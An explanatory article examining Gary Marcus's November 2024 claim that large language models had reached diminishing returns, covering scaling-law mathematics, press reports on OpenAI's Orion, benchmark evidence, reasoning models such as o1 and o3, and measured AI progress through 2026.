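# Gary Marcus's November 2024 claim that large language models had reached diminishing returns

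## Scaling laws and the reports of November 2024

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI. In November 2024 he declared in *CONFIRMED*, a post on his Substack newsletter, that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had reached diminishing returns. He was responding to press reports that OpenAI's next big model, called Orion internally, had disappointed its testers.

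Whether Marcus was right depends a good deal on what "diminishing returns" means. The phrase has a fairly exact meaning in the research that led companies to build ever larger models, but newspapers use it much more loosely.

### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then try to make the model more useful or better at reasoning. They may train it further on examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer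 is correct.

Test-time compute, also called inference-time compute, is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. For instance, a model can generate several candidate solutions and compare them before choosing one. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, relied on test-time compute.

More computing power can go into any of these. Until 2024, though, most of the improvement had come from larger pretraining runs. Marcus was referring to this kind of growth when he wrote of "pure scaling", meaning more data and compute with no change to the basic design.

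### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's prediction error, called the loss, and its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, averaged over many tokens. At a loss of 3, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5 percent.

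Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out how fast the loss falls. The group, at OpenAI, trained models with as few as 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Plotted on logarithmic scales, loss against compute gave a straight line. For models of the best size for their budget, with enough data, the fit was

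L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute spent on training, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary.

The exponent is tiny. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11 percent. A model with a loss of 3.00 would get to 2.67 with ten times the compute, to 2.38 with a hundred times and to 2.12 with a thousand times, so each step costs ten times as much as the last and buys slightly less. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), turned the formula round: if accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, then the compute required grows as the 20th power of the accuracy one wants. (Halving the loss is a big change, admittedly. Going from 3 to 1.5 raises the typical chance given to the right token from 5 percent to 22.)

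Developers valued this weak relation because it was regular. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the line holds over so many orders of magnitude that developers can use small models to forecast how a large one will perform. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, its flagship model of March 2023. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the company fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of computer code.

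The line cannot continue forever, because human text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. Many later formulas add a floor below which the loss cannot go. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, with a slope that can differ from one set of experiments to another. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own equations would start to contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaflop-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second.) Ord's figure for GPT-4 is about 230,000 petaflop-days, so by 2023 OpenAI had passed the point where the first version of the law was supposed to fail.

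Kaplan and colleagues thought that most extra compute should go into larger models, with the data growing slowly. In 2022 researchers corrected this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute and a quarter of the data. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* summarises their result as doubling both the parameters and the data for every fourfold increase in compute. A hundredfold increase therefore requires ten times the text, and by 2024 it was unclear where that text would come from.

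All of this concerns pretraining. Researchers have found similar regularities in post-training and test-time compute but have not agreed on one formula for them, as *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) notes.

### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

Returns to scale, in the ordinary sense, had diminished from the beginning. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that because the relations were power laws "there are diminishing returns with increasing scale". People in the field already knew about this built-in flattening of the curve before the leak from OpenAI. The AI writer Gwern made the same point on 14 November 2024, commenting at the economics blog Econlib that the "returns have always diminished, right from the start". Gwern was replying to the economist Scott Sumner, who had just cited the Orion news as support for his own doubts.

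A model could instead fall short of the scaling law, with a higher loss than the line through its smaller predecessors predicted. Developers would then get less improvement than even the flattening curve had led them to expect. Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, argues that "diminishing returns" really means this kind of shortfall when people apply the phrase to scaling, and this is the kind that would upset the companies' plans.

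A model can also disappoint by being less useful than people had hoped. This can happen even if the scaling law holds perfectly, because a law about loss does not determine which abilities a model will gain. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would make models better at actual language tasks, and noted that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in ability. In practice, loss and ability have tended to improve together, but not reliably enough to predict a coding score from a loss curve.

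Company leaders did not always distinguish between the two. Earlier in 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that deep learning gets "predictably better with scale", meaning better at helping people solve hard problems, as Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024) recalled. That is a far stronger claim than anything in the 2020 paper. In Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought both camps had a point, because scaling still worked technically but the average user noticed its effects less and less.

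### What the press reported

The first story came out on Saturday 9 November, when Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information, a subscription news site, that OpenAI's GPT models were improving more slowly. Altman had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship, according to extracts that the journalist Garrison Lovely published in The Obsolete Newsletter. Some employees who had used or tested Orion now said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One employee said it was better at language tasks but might be no better at coding. It might also cost more to run.

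Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of good training text. OpenAI had tried to fill the gap with synthetic data, which is text written by other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports that part of Orion's training material came from GPT-4 and o1, and that an employee warned Orion could resemble them in some respects. OpenAI had also set up a "Foundations Team" under Nick Ryder in response to the shortage.

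Palazzolo and colleagues suggested that Orion could test the scaling laws. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI and Others Seek New Path To Smarter AI*, they described these laws as the assumption that LLMs would "continue to improve at the same pace" given more data and compute. But under the scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by the same percentage, so the pace holds only if compute keeps multiplying.

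Reuters followed on 11 November with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which had a named source, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the earliest champions of scale. He told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The 2010s had been "the age of scaling", he said, and "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." He would not describe what his new company, Safe Superintelligence, was doing instead. His statement carries weight because it contradicted what he had long argued. He also stood to gain, since his start-up had less money and fewer chips than its rivals and would benefit if size no longer determined which company led.

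Hu and Tong cited three unnamed people who described delays and disappointing results inside the laboratories in the effort to surpass GPT-4. Some of the causes they reported were engineering problems. A large training run can cost tens of millions of dollars, the hardware is complicated enough to break down during the run, and researchers may not know how good the model is until the run ends, months later. Power shortages had delayed some runs. Developers had also used up the easily accessible data.

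Bloomberg's story of 13 November, which NDTV carried, reported setbacks at Google and Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Two people said that Orion had missed OpenAI's performance targets and that, as of late summer, it did badly on coding questions it had not been trained on, partly because there was not enough code to train it on. Three people said that the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule, and one person said that it did better than its predecessor on evaluations, but not by as much as it should have, given its size and cost. Google said it was pleased with Gemini's progress. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic pointed to a podcast in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would bet on the scaling laws continuing but was not certain they would.

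### How much the reports establish

Three newsrooms heard similar accounts within five days from people at or close to the companies, and there is little reason to doubt that the new models disappointed their developers. But apart from Sutskever, the people who described the disappointing results were anonymous, and they spoke mostly about coding, evaluations and general impressions. No company published a loss curve. OpenAI had shown with GPT-4 that it could forecast a model's loss, so it was well placed to know whether Orion's loss matched the forecast, but it released neither the forecast nor the result. The reports are good evidence that the models' usefulness improved less than people expected, but they don't establish whether the models' loss was higher than the scaling laws predicted.

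Gwern's comment at Econlib lists what might have happened with Orion. Training could have become unstable, or the model could have learned less than predicted. It could have predicted text as well as expected but scored no better on tests, or scored better on tests without impressing users. Or OpenAI might not have made Orion much bigger. Ord puts the increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 70 times, which on Kaplan's exponent cuts the loss by 19 percent. If Orion used only ten times GPT-4's compute, the law predicts a cut of 11 percent, so OpenAI should have seen a smaller jump.

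A much larger training run may not have been possible yet. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, said that a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute could need up to a million GPUs, more than any known cluster had (Booth, 2024, *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*). Sevilla had also talked to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, and his impression was that they had extremely high hopes and had expected AI to be able to write a PhD thesis by then.

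The shortage of data is also less certain than it sounded. Gwern pointed out that the large web crawls used in training leave out whole sites such as Twitter, that Google has scanned far more books than the few million in published training sets, and that a company with billions of dollars can license archives or pay people to write. On that view, developers had run out of free text but could still buy more. Synthetic text was the cheap alternative, but Orion's testers were unhappy with it.

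People outside the companies heard little about the loss itself, and what they heard was mixed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Booth that the company had not seen "any signs of deviations from scaling laws", though a company that depends on raising money for larger models was unlikely to volunteer the opposite. Lambert had heard nothing from inside the laboratories to suggest that the laws were failing, but he wrote that the curves were starting to bend slightly away from the straight line and that developers were straightening them by spending more. Anthropic's Jack Clark soon confirmed on the record that gains in test scores had slowed. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted that December, he granted that talk of a wall was true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models had been gaining less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had.

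## What Marcus claimed and on what evidence

### The 2022 essay

Marcus had been making his argument for more than two years when the Orion story broke. He set it out in March 2022 in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the science magazine Nautilus. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, and it is the method used to build language models. GPT-3 was then OpenAI's best-known model, and GPT-4 came out a year later.

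Marcus found "serious holes in the scaling argument" and argued that predicting words well was not the same as understanding them. He also called the scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever", and compared them to Moore's law, the trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* notes that the Chinchilla team, which measured such laws, had no theoretical basis for its findings and did not determine whether they would hold at larger scales.

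Marcus wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". He cited DeepMind's tests of models larger than GPT-3, which found that scaling began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and Google's finding that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had also given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and added that "You are now dead."

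His worry about abstraction is older still, and he described its origin in *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann for a computing magazine. In 1998 he trained small neural networks to copy their input, using only even numbers written in binary. They could copy some even numbers they had not seen, but systematically failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never had to produce a 1 in the last place. Anyone who had grasped the rule "repeat what you are given" could have copied the odd numbers too. Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at filling in between their examples and poor at going beyond them, and he thinks this is still true of today's far larger ones. If he is right, more data helps mainly by leaving fewer cases outside the training set.

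Marcus recalled in 2024 that, in response to the essay, Altman alluded to a "mediocre deep learning skeptic", Elon Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman mocked the title, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, denied that there was a wall. These reactions are partly why the 2024 posts sound so triumphant.

GPT-4 then came out, and Marcus later described it as "vastly better" than GPT-3. His phrase "perhaps already approaching" was wrong as a hint about the next model. He admitted to TIME that he hadn't known exactly when the wall would come and that "we did get some more progress". But GPT-4 did not settle whether scaling could fix false statements and reasoning errors.

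### The posts of 9 and 10 November 2024

In *CONFIRMED*, Marcus offered two new pieces of evidence, both of them remarks. One was from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had said on a podcast that companies were adding graphics chips at the same rate as before but "we're not getting the intelligent improvements at all out of it". Marcus took this as an investor's way of saying "deep learning is hitting a wall". Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he had little to gain by talking progress down. But he gave no measurements, and by April 2026 he was discussing breakthroughs in reasoning and coding agents, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026).

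The other remark was a post on X by Amir Efrati of The Information, who wrote that Orion "shows how GPT improvements are slowing down". Marcus published his own post within moments of seeing it. Efrati was summarising a story he had just written with two colleagues, so the post and the story are one piece of evidence. The details were also more mixed than his summary. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* recounts that OpenAI staff told reporters Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training.

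Both remarks fit Marcus's prediction, and both came from people in a good position to hear what was happening. But "confirmed" was too strong, because neither remark was about loss.

The next day, in *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss*, Marcus shared a post by a researcher who runs an algorithmic trading company. The post suggested that a second major company had run into the same problem as OpenAI. Marcus called this "obviously just a rumor" but found it plausible, and he thought that if it proved true there could be "the AI equivalent of a bank run". The rumour was consistent with Bloomberg's report three days later of setbacks at Google and Anthropic.

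Marcus was more careful in this second post, writing on 10 November that he strongly suspected LLMs had reached diminishing returns, where on 9 November he had written that they "indeed" had. He repeated that the scaling laws were "merely empirical generalizations", which had held while there was enough fresh data and compute. He added that nobody had ever given a principled argument that scaling would cure hallucinations or reasoning errors, or that synthetic data could supply the models indefinitely. That criticism is fair, because the case for scaling rested on a record of falling loss.

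### Four claims

The first post's title is about LLMs, but the next day's post is about "diminishing returns for pure scaling", which is much narrower. Marcus could be right about pure scaling but wrong about LLMs if a company found that larger pretraining runs were no longer worth the money, moved its spending to post-training or test-time compute, and kept producing better LLMs.

He also made predictions about reliability and money, which brings the total to four claims. Whether he was right depends on the claim.

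Marcus's pretraining claim is that adding data and compute to pretraining no longer improves models as much as the scaling laws had led people to expect. He said these methods "worked miracles for a while, but those days may well be over". He went further in TIME, saying that the companies had made predictions from their supposed laws "and the systems are not meeting them". That would mean models were falling short of the scaling law itself, which no published figures showed. A much larger pretraining run that delivered the forecast gain would count against the pretraining claim.

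The progress claim is that language models as a whole had stopped improving much. The title of his 9 November post reads this way, and so does his remark to TIME later that month: "Now it seems like we are stuck." A large improvement in language models by any method would refute this claim.

The reliability claim does not depend on Orion. Marcus wrote that there is "no principled solution to hallucinations" in systems that work only from the statistics of language, with no explicit representation of facts and no explicit tools for reasoning over them. This is hard to refute, since a company could remove nine in ten false statements without having a principled solution. The claim also does not cover systems that use more than statistics, such as a language model that looks up facts in a database.

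On the economics, Marcus predicted that "profits will be elusive" and that the financial bubble "may burst quickly". He thought investors had valued OpenAI and Microsoft on the assumption that scaling would turn LLMs into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. If scaling stalled, he argued, every company would end up with much the same model and no advantage that its rivals couldn't copy. Price wars would then hold revenue down while chips stayed expensive. Even Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, might suffer. This argument depends on companies converging, so it would still hold if the technology improved considerably, as long as they all progressed together.

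### The April 2024 evidence and what became of it

In November Marcus said he had first seen "direct empirical evidence" of diminishing returns in April, though at the time he had called it tentative. He had presented it in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, a response to Ethan Mollick, a popular writer on AI who had claimed that LLM capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus looked up the study behind the claim and found that it was about efficiency. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. He was right to object, because a model can need less compute without becoming any better.

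To see whether models had improved, Marcus plotted the scores of successive GPT models on two tests. One was MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. GPT-3 scored roughly 43 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, according to Brain Drip, a site that explains AI. GPT-4 Turbo, the April 2024 model, scored only slightly higher, at 86.7 percent, according to *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public table of test results.

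Marcus himself raised the objection that scores near the top of a scale have little room to improve, which statisticians call restriction of range. "You can't go from 85 to 115 on MMLU", he said. He thought the practical ceiling might be 95, since some of the questions are faulty. His "gut sense" was that models had not reached the ceiling and that the flattening was real.

Marcus was right that there was room left on MMLU. By 2025 OpenAI had recorded 93.3 percent for its reasoning model o3, which halves GPT-4 Turbo's errors. But the test was already too easy to show differences between good models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a gap between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a month after Marcus's post, of about 1 point on MMLU and 9 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten possible answers to each question. Changing the wording of the prompt alone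 can move an MMLU score by 4 or 5 points. Other tests had more room for improvement. In OpenAI's table, the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 49.3 percent for GPT-4 Turbo to 83.4 percent for o3 a year later, while the MMLU score rose by less than 7 points.

The second test was better chosen because the models were too far from the top score for that to explain a small gain. It used Connections, a daily New York Times puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups. Marcus guessed that bright people score 90 percent or more, and the models scored far lower. Using data from Lech Mazur, who runs a benchmark based on the puzzle, Marcus found a big jump from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and then only a modest one to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In Mazur's first results, on 267 puzzles, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.2 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0.

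Models were still poor at the game Connections when Marcus declared his forecast confirmed, though they later improved. In Stony Brook's *Study Finds NYT Connections Game Defeats Best AI Models* (2024), published that same month, the best model fully solved only 18 percent of more than 400 games, and even novice human players did better.

| Test | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
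| MMLU | 86.7% (OpenAI) | 93.3% for o3 in 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Connections | 31.0 (Mazur) | 92.7% for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 |

The last figure is from The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmarks. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and the newsletter listed it in a table for older models, so it may not hold the record. The two Connections scores may also come from different sets of puzzles, but that could not plausibly explain the difference between 31 and 92.7. On MMLU, CodeSOTA, which collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5.2 at 92.4 percent in 2026, slightly below o3. Developers now have little reason to report the test. Even on MMLU-Pro, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached 91.2 percent by early 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

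These later scores count against the progress claim, but neither they nor the plots Marcus drew in April 2024 can settle the pretraining claim. Testing whether scaling still works requires a model that used much more pretraining compute than its predecessor, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-4 Turbo was such a model. Marcus had "always suspected" that it was a failed attempt at GPT-5, but he offered no evidence. If GPT-4 Turbo was about the same size as GPT-4, the scaling laws would predict a small gain.

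His description of the preceding year was more accurate. He noticed that five to seven models had caught up with GPT-4 and that none was clearly ahead. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, later found that GPT-4 had led for about a year, longer than any model since. The next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. So there was a lull, and Marcus was writing at the end of it, but he had little reason to think it would continue. GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3, as TIME pointed out, and only 13 months had passed since GPT-4's release.

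### Neurosymbolic AI and the warning about US policy

Marcus wrote in April 2024 that reliable AI was "surely achievable", but that researchers might have to go back to the drawing board. He wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. A symbol is a pattern that stands for something, as a variable does in algebra. The rule x = y + 2 gives the right answer for every value of y, including values nobody has tried. The networks in his 1998 experiment lacked a rule of this kind.

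In his 2022 Nautilus essay, he gave several reasons to expect that combining neural networks with symbolic programs would work. Much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and a network that learns everything from scratch doesn't use it. Symbolic programs do arithmetic reliably, and engineers can verify them formally, whereas it's hard to see why a neural network gives the answer it does. He also pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. He still wanted to include neural networks because symbolic programs alone had done badly at recognising images and speech.

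Marcus's best examples of successful neurosymbolic AI are from DeepMind. AlphaGo combined a neural network with a symbolic search through possible moves, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins using carefully built representations of their structure. He told Hoffmann that AlphaFold, whose makers had just won a Nobel Prize, was neurosymbolic. Both systems are impressive, but each does one job, and it isn't obvious how to get from them to a general assistant. The category is also very broad. If it includes AlphaFold, it probably also includes a language model that writes and runs a program to check a calculation. Marcus told Hoffmann that combining neural and symbolic approaches would not be sufficient but "might get us part of the way there".

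Marcus complained that investors would fund almost nothing except LLMs, and he thought the US government had made the same mistake. He wrote that policy rested on the assumption that returns to scaling would not diminish, and that the country had put "all its AI eggs in the LLM basket". He argued that a rival that invested in other approaches could overtake it.

Marcus's charge had some basis. An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and the government set the threshold above the largest models of the time because it expected bigger ones. The limits on chip exports to China rested on the same expectation, as TIME explained, and would matter less if progress came to depend on better algorithms. Both measures show that officials expected models to keep growing, but neither steered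 research money towards LLMs or away from anything else, so they support a weaker claim than the one Marcus made.

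## Reasoning models as the main counterargument

When Marcus published *CONFIRMED*, OpenAI's o1 had been available in preview for two months. It was a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI staff reportedly called it "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests that its gains did not come from a bigger pretraining run. Marcus's critics could therefore accept almost everything in the Orion reports and still deny that language models were stuck.

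### The replies of November 2024

On 14 November, after Marcus had written on X that his predictions had come true, Altman posted "there is no wall", TIME reported. He offered no evidence, and because his company was raising billions of dollars for chips, he was unlikely to say publicly that there was one.

Amodei at least gave a reason to expect scaling to continue. Critics had claimed at every stage that it would fail, most recently because data would run out or models couldn't reason, and he had often seen them proved wrong. But he admitted that he wasn't certain. Scaling laws are "not laws of the universe", he said in a podcast passage that Willison (2024) reproduced from Bloomberg, but "empirical regularities". Marcus had been saying the same thing since 2022, but he and Amodei disagreed about whether to bet on those regularities. Amodei had already done so, saying that if Anthropic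 could not produce more powerful models, it would have "failed deeply as a company".

Sevilla, of Epoch AI, argued that nobody had yet run the experiment that would show whether scaling had stopped working. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3 and used about 100 times the compute. Another 19 months later, no model with 100 times GPT-4's compute existed, so a lull should have been expected. This is a good answer to the claim that progress had stopped, but it does less to explain why Orion disappointed its testers. Sevilla is a more disinterested witness than Altman or Amodei because he had no model to sell.

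The journalist Garrison Lovely concluded that returns to larger pretraining runs were plateauing but that deep learning as a whole was not, because o1 offered another way to use compute to improve models' abilities. Both conclusions suited Lovely, who had predicted in June that the next generation of models would disappoint and was writing a book about the race to build superintelligence. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, published by the European think tank CFG, makes the same case by comparing deep learning to the car industry around 2010, when improvements to combustion engines were slowing just as the first hybrids and electric cars reached the market.

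### How o1 turns compute into accuracy

o1 writes out a chain of thought, a long working-out that comes before the answer. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to notice its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the current one fails. A longer chain takes more test-time compute.

On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, GPT-4o solved 9 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, and o1 solved 74 percent. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised GPT-4o to 13 percent and o1 to 83 percent. Using a trained scoring function to pick from 1,000 attempts raised o1 to 93 percent. Because repeated attempts helped GPT-4o so little, most of the improvement must have come from the new training.

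OpenAI also published a chart showing o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. If ten times the compute adds 15 percentage points, the next 15 points require a hundred times the original amount, and the 15 after that require a thousand times. OpenAI left the numbers off the axis, so outsiders could not work out how much compute the gains required.

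Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares the o1 chart with results from brute force, where researchers ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Those results also made a nearly straight line between about 20 and 80 percent, so the shape of o1's line is weak evidence that it reasons efficiently. A steeper line, or one that levelled off at a higher score, would have been more impressive. Returns to test-time compute diminish, as returns to pretraining do, but this alone doesn't make the technology a dead end, since language models already had diminishing returns in 2020 and still improved afterward.

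### o3 and the price of a puzzle

On 20 December 2024, six weeks after Marcus's post, OpenAI announced o3. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the model solved 25.2 percent of FrontierMath, a set of several hundred advanced problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* gives o3's rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, as 2727, which placed it 175th in the world.

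The result that attracted the most attention was on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed to test whether a system can adapt to something new. Most people find the puzzles easy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the best GPT models' scores rose from 0 percent in 2020 to 5 percent in 2024.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3, December 2024 |
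|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 50.6% | 77.3% | 88% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,673 | 2,727 |
| ARC-AGI | 5% | 25–32% | 75.7–87.5% |

o3's two ARC-AGI scores came from two levels of spending. At ARC Prize's revised prices, the lower score cost $26 a puzzle and the higher one $4,560, while a person would do a puzzle for about $5. The expensive setting used 172 times as much compute and gained 12 points, or about 5 points for every tenfold increase. OpenAI had also trained this version on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model. Costs do fall, though. Forethought estimated that the compute bill for a given result was dropping about fourfold a year, which would remove a thousandfold gap in five years.

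Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough, but he also wrote, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." He thought training bigger models on more data was not enough and further progress would depend on new ideas. His assessment supports Marcus's view that scaling alone had reached diminishing returns, but contradicts his view that language models were stuck.

### Marcus's answer

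At the Ignite conference on 19 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of "the emergence of a new scaling law" for test-time compute. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and was spending heavily on data centres, so it stood to benefit from a new reason to buy chips. Marcus replied in a post called *A new AI scaling law shell game*.

Marcus argued that the new scaling laws, like the old one, were only generalisations from experience and would also stop holding. He added that test-time scaling was expensive by definition and unreliable, since o1 did no better than GPT-4 on some tasks. OpenAI's own data supported the point about unreliability. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some kinds of writing. Marcus guessed that the method worked best in closed domains such as mathematics, where developers can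 produce plenty of reliable synthetic data, and less well in open-ended ones.

Marcus also complained that "scaling" used to mean a precise forecast of how well a model would do, and now meant "I think it will get better, not sure how much". He was right that nobody could have forecast a budget from o1's chart. But he gave the old scaling law too much credit, since it predicted a model's loss and not how useful the model would be. He also described the promised gains as exponential, although Kaplan and colleagues had written about diminishing returns from the start.

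In early December Marcus told the journalist Casey Newton that AI would definitely improve but that generative AI "may or may not". If it did, he expected the improvement to come from something other than more data and compute. Newton had pointed out in the Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* that GPT-4 could answer the questions Marcus had used to embarrass GPT-2 and GPT-3. Marcus suspected that developers had trained the newer models on his published examples, and said that models still got slight variations wrong.

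By February 2025, Marcus was arguing in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that the need for test-time compute proved his old point that pure LLMs would require new techniques. He added that GPT-4 had been the last big improvement across the board, and that reasoning models had improved mainly at coding and mathematics. He conceded that he hadn't foreseen how well a system like Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work.

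The obvious objection is that Marcus had changed his claim. In November he said that LLMs had reached diminishing returns and that "we are stuck", but when they then improved through another method, he treated that as support for his view. His defence is better than his critics allow, because his 2022 essay called for new techniques and, two weeks before o3, he told Newton what kind of progress to expect. But it supports only his claim about pure scaling. If every new training method counts as an exception to "LLMs", no improvement in language models could ever count against him. New methods are also common. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told TIME that every tenfold increase in scale had required different innovations.

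Marcus also argued that the new techniques were partly neurosymbolic. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had a "rule-based reward system", and he wrote "Neurosymbolic for the win!" This stretches the term. In R1's training, simple programs checked some answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and the results determined how the network's parameters changed. The rules stayed in the training software, so when R1 answers a question, it is a neural network producing text, with no separate symbolic component to apply rules. A program also calculated the errors that trained the networks in Marcus's own 1998 experiment, and he presented those networks as examples of what neural networks lack. The label fits AlphaGo much better, because it runs a symbolic search while it plays.

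Chollet, who favours combining deep learning with program search, thought o3 probably searched through possible solutions. But he said its "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, which another model had to judge, rather than symbolic code that a computer could execute. He was speculating about a secret design, but if he was right, o3 is not neurosymbolic in the sense Marcus had in mind.

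### Progress from late 2024 to December 2026

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023. When Marcus declared his forecast confirmed, the best model was o1-mini, which scored 136.6, a gain of about 10 points in 18 months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a further gain of 26 points in 21 months. Epoch AI estimates that scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

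An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that in April 2024, the month Marcus published his first charts of diminishing returns, the best score began to rise almost twice as fast. The date is only a statistical estimate, and Epoch AI warns that its data from before 2023 are uncertain. The scores are also in arbitrary units, so one shouldn't read "twice as fast" too literally.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, left far more room for improvement than MMLU, the benchmark whose scores Marcus plotted. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, so the comparison isn't exact, but tools could not have raised the score that far if the technology had stopped improving.

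METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on each task and found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For o3 it was about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length was doubling every 3.6 months. That is about 20 times o3's figure, though METR changed the set of tasks in between.

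It may seem odd that the length of tasks can grow this fast while many test scores creep up by a point or two. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain it with some simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. It has even odds of finishing when

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

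At 99 percent accuracy per step, n is about 69. At 99.9 percent it is about 693. On a test of single steps, the second model scores less than one point higher and looks like a case of diminishing returns, but it can do jobs ten times as long. (Even odds are not much comfort to someone who needs the job done. For a 99 percent chance of success, the better model can manage only about 10 steps.)

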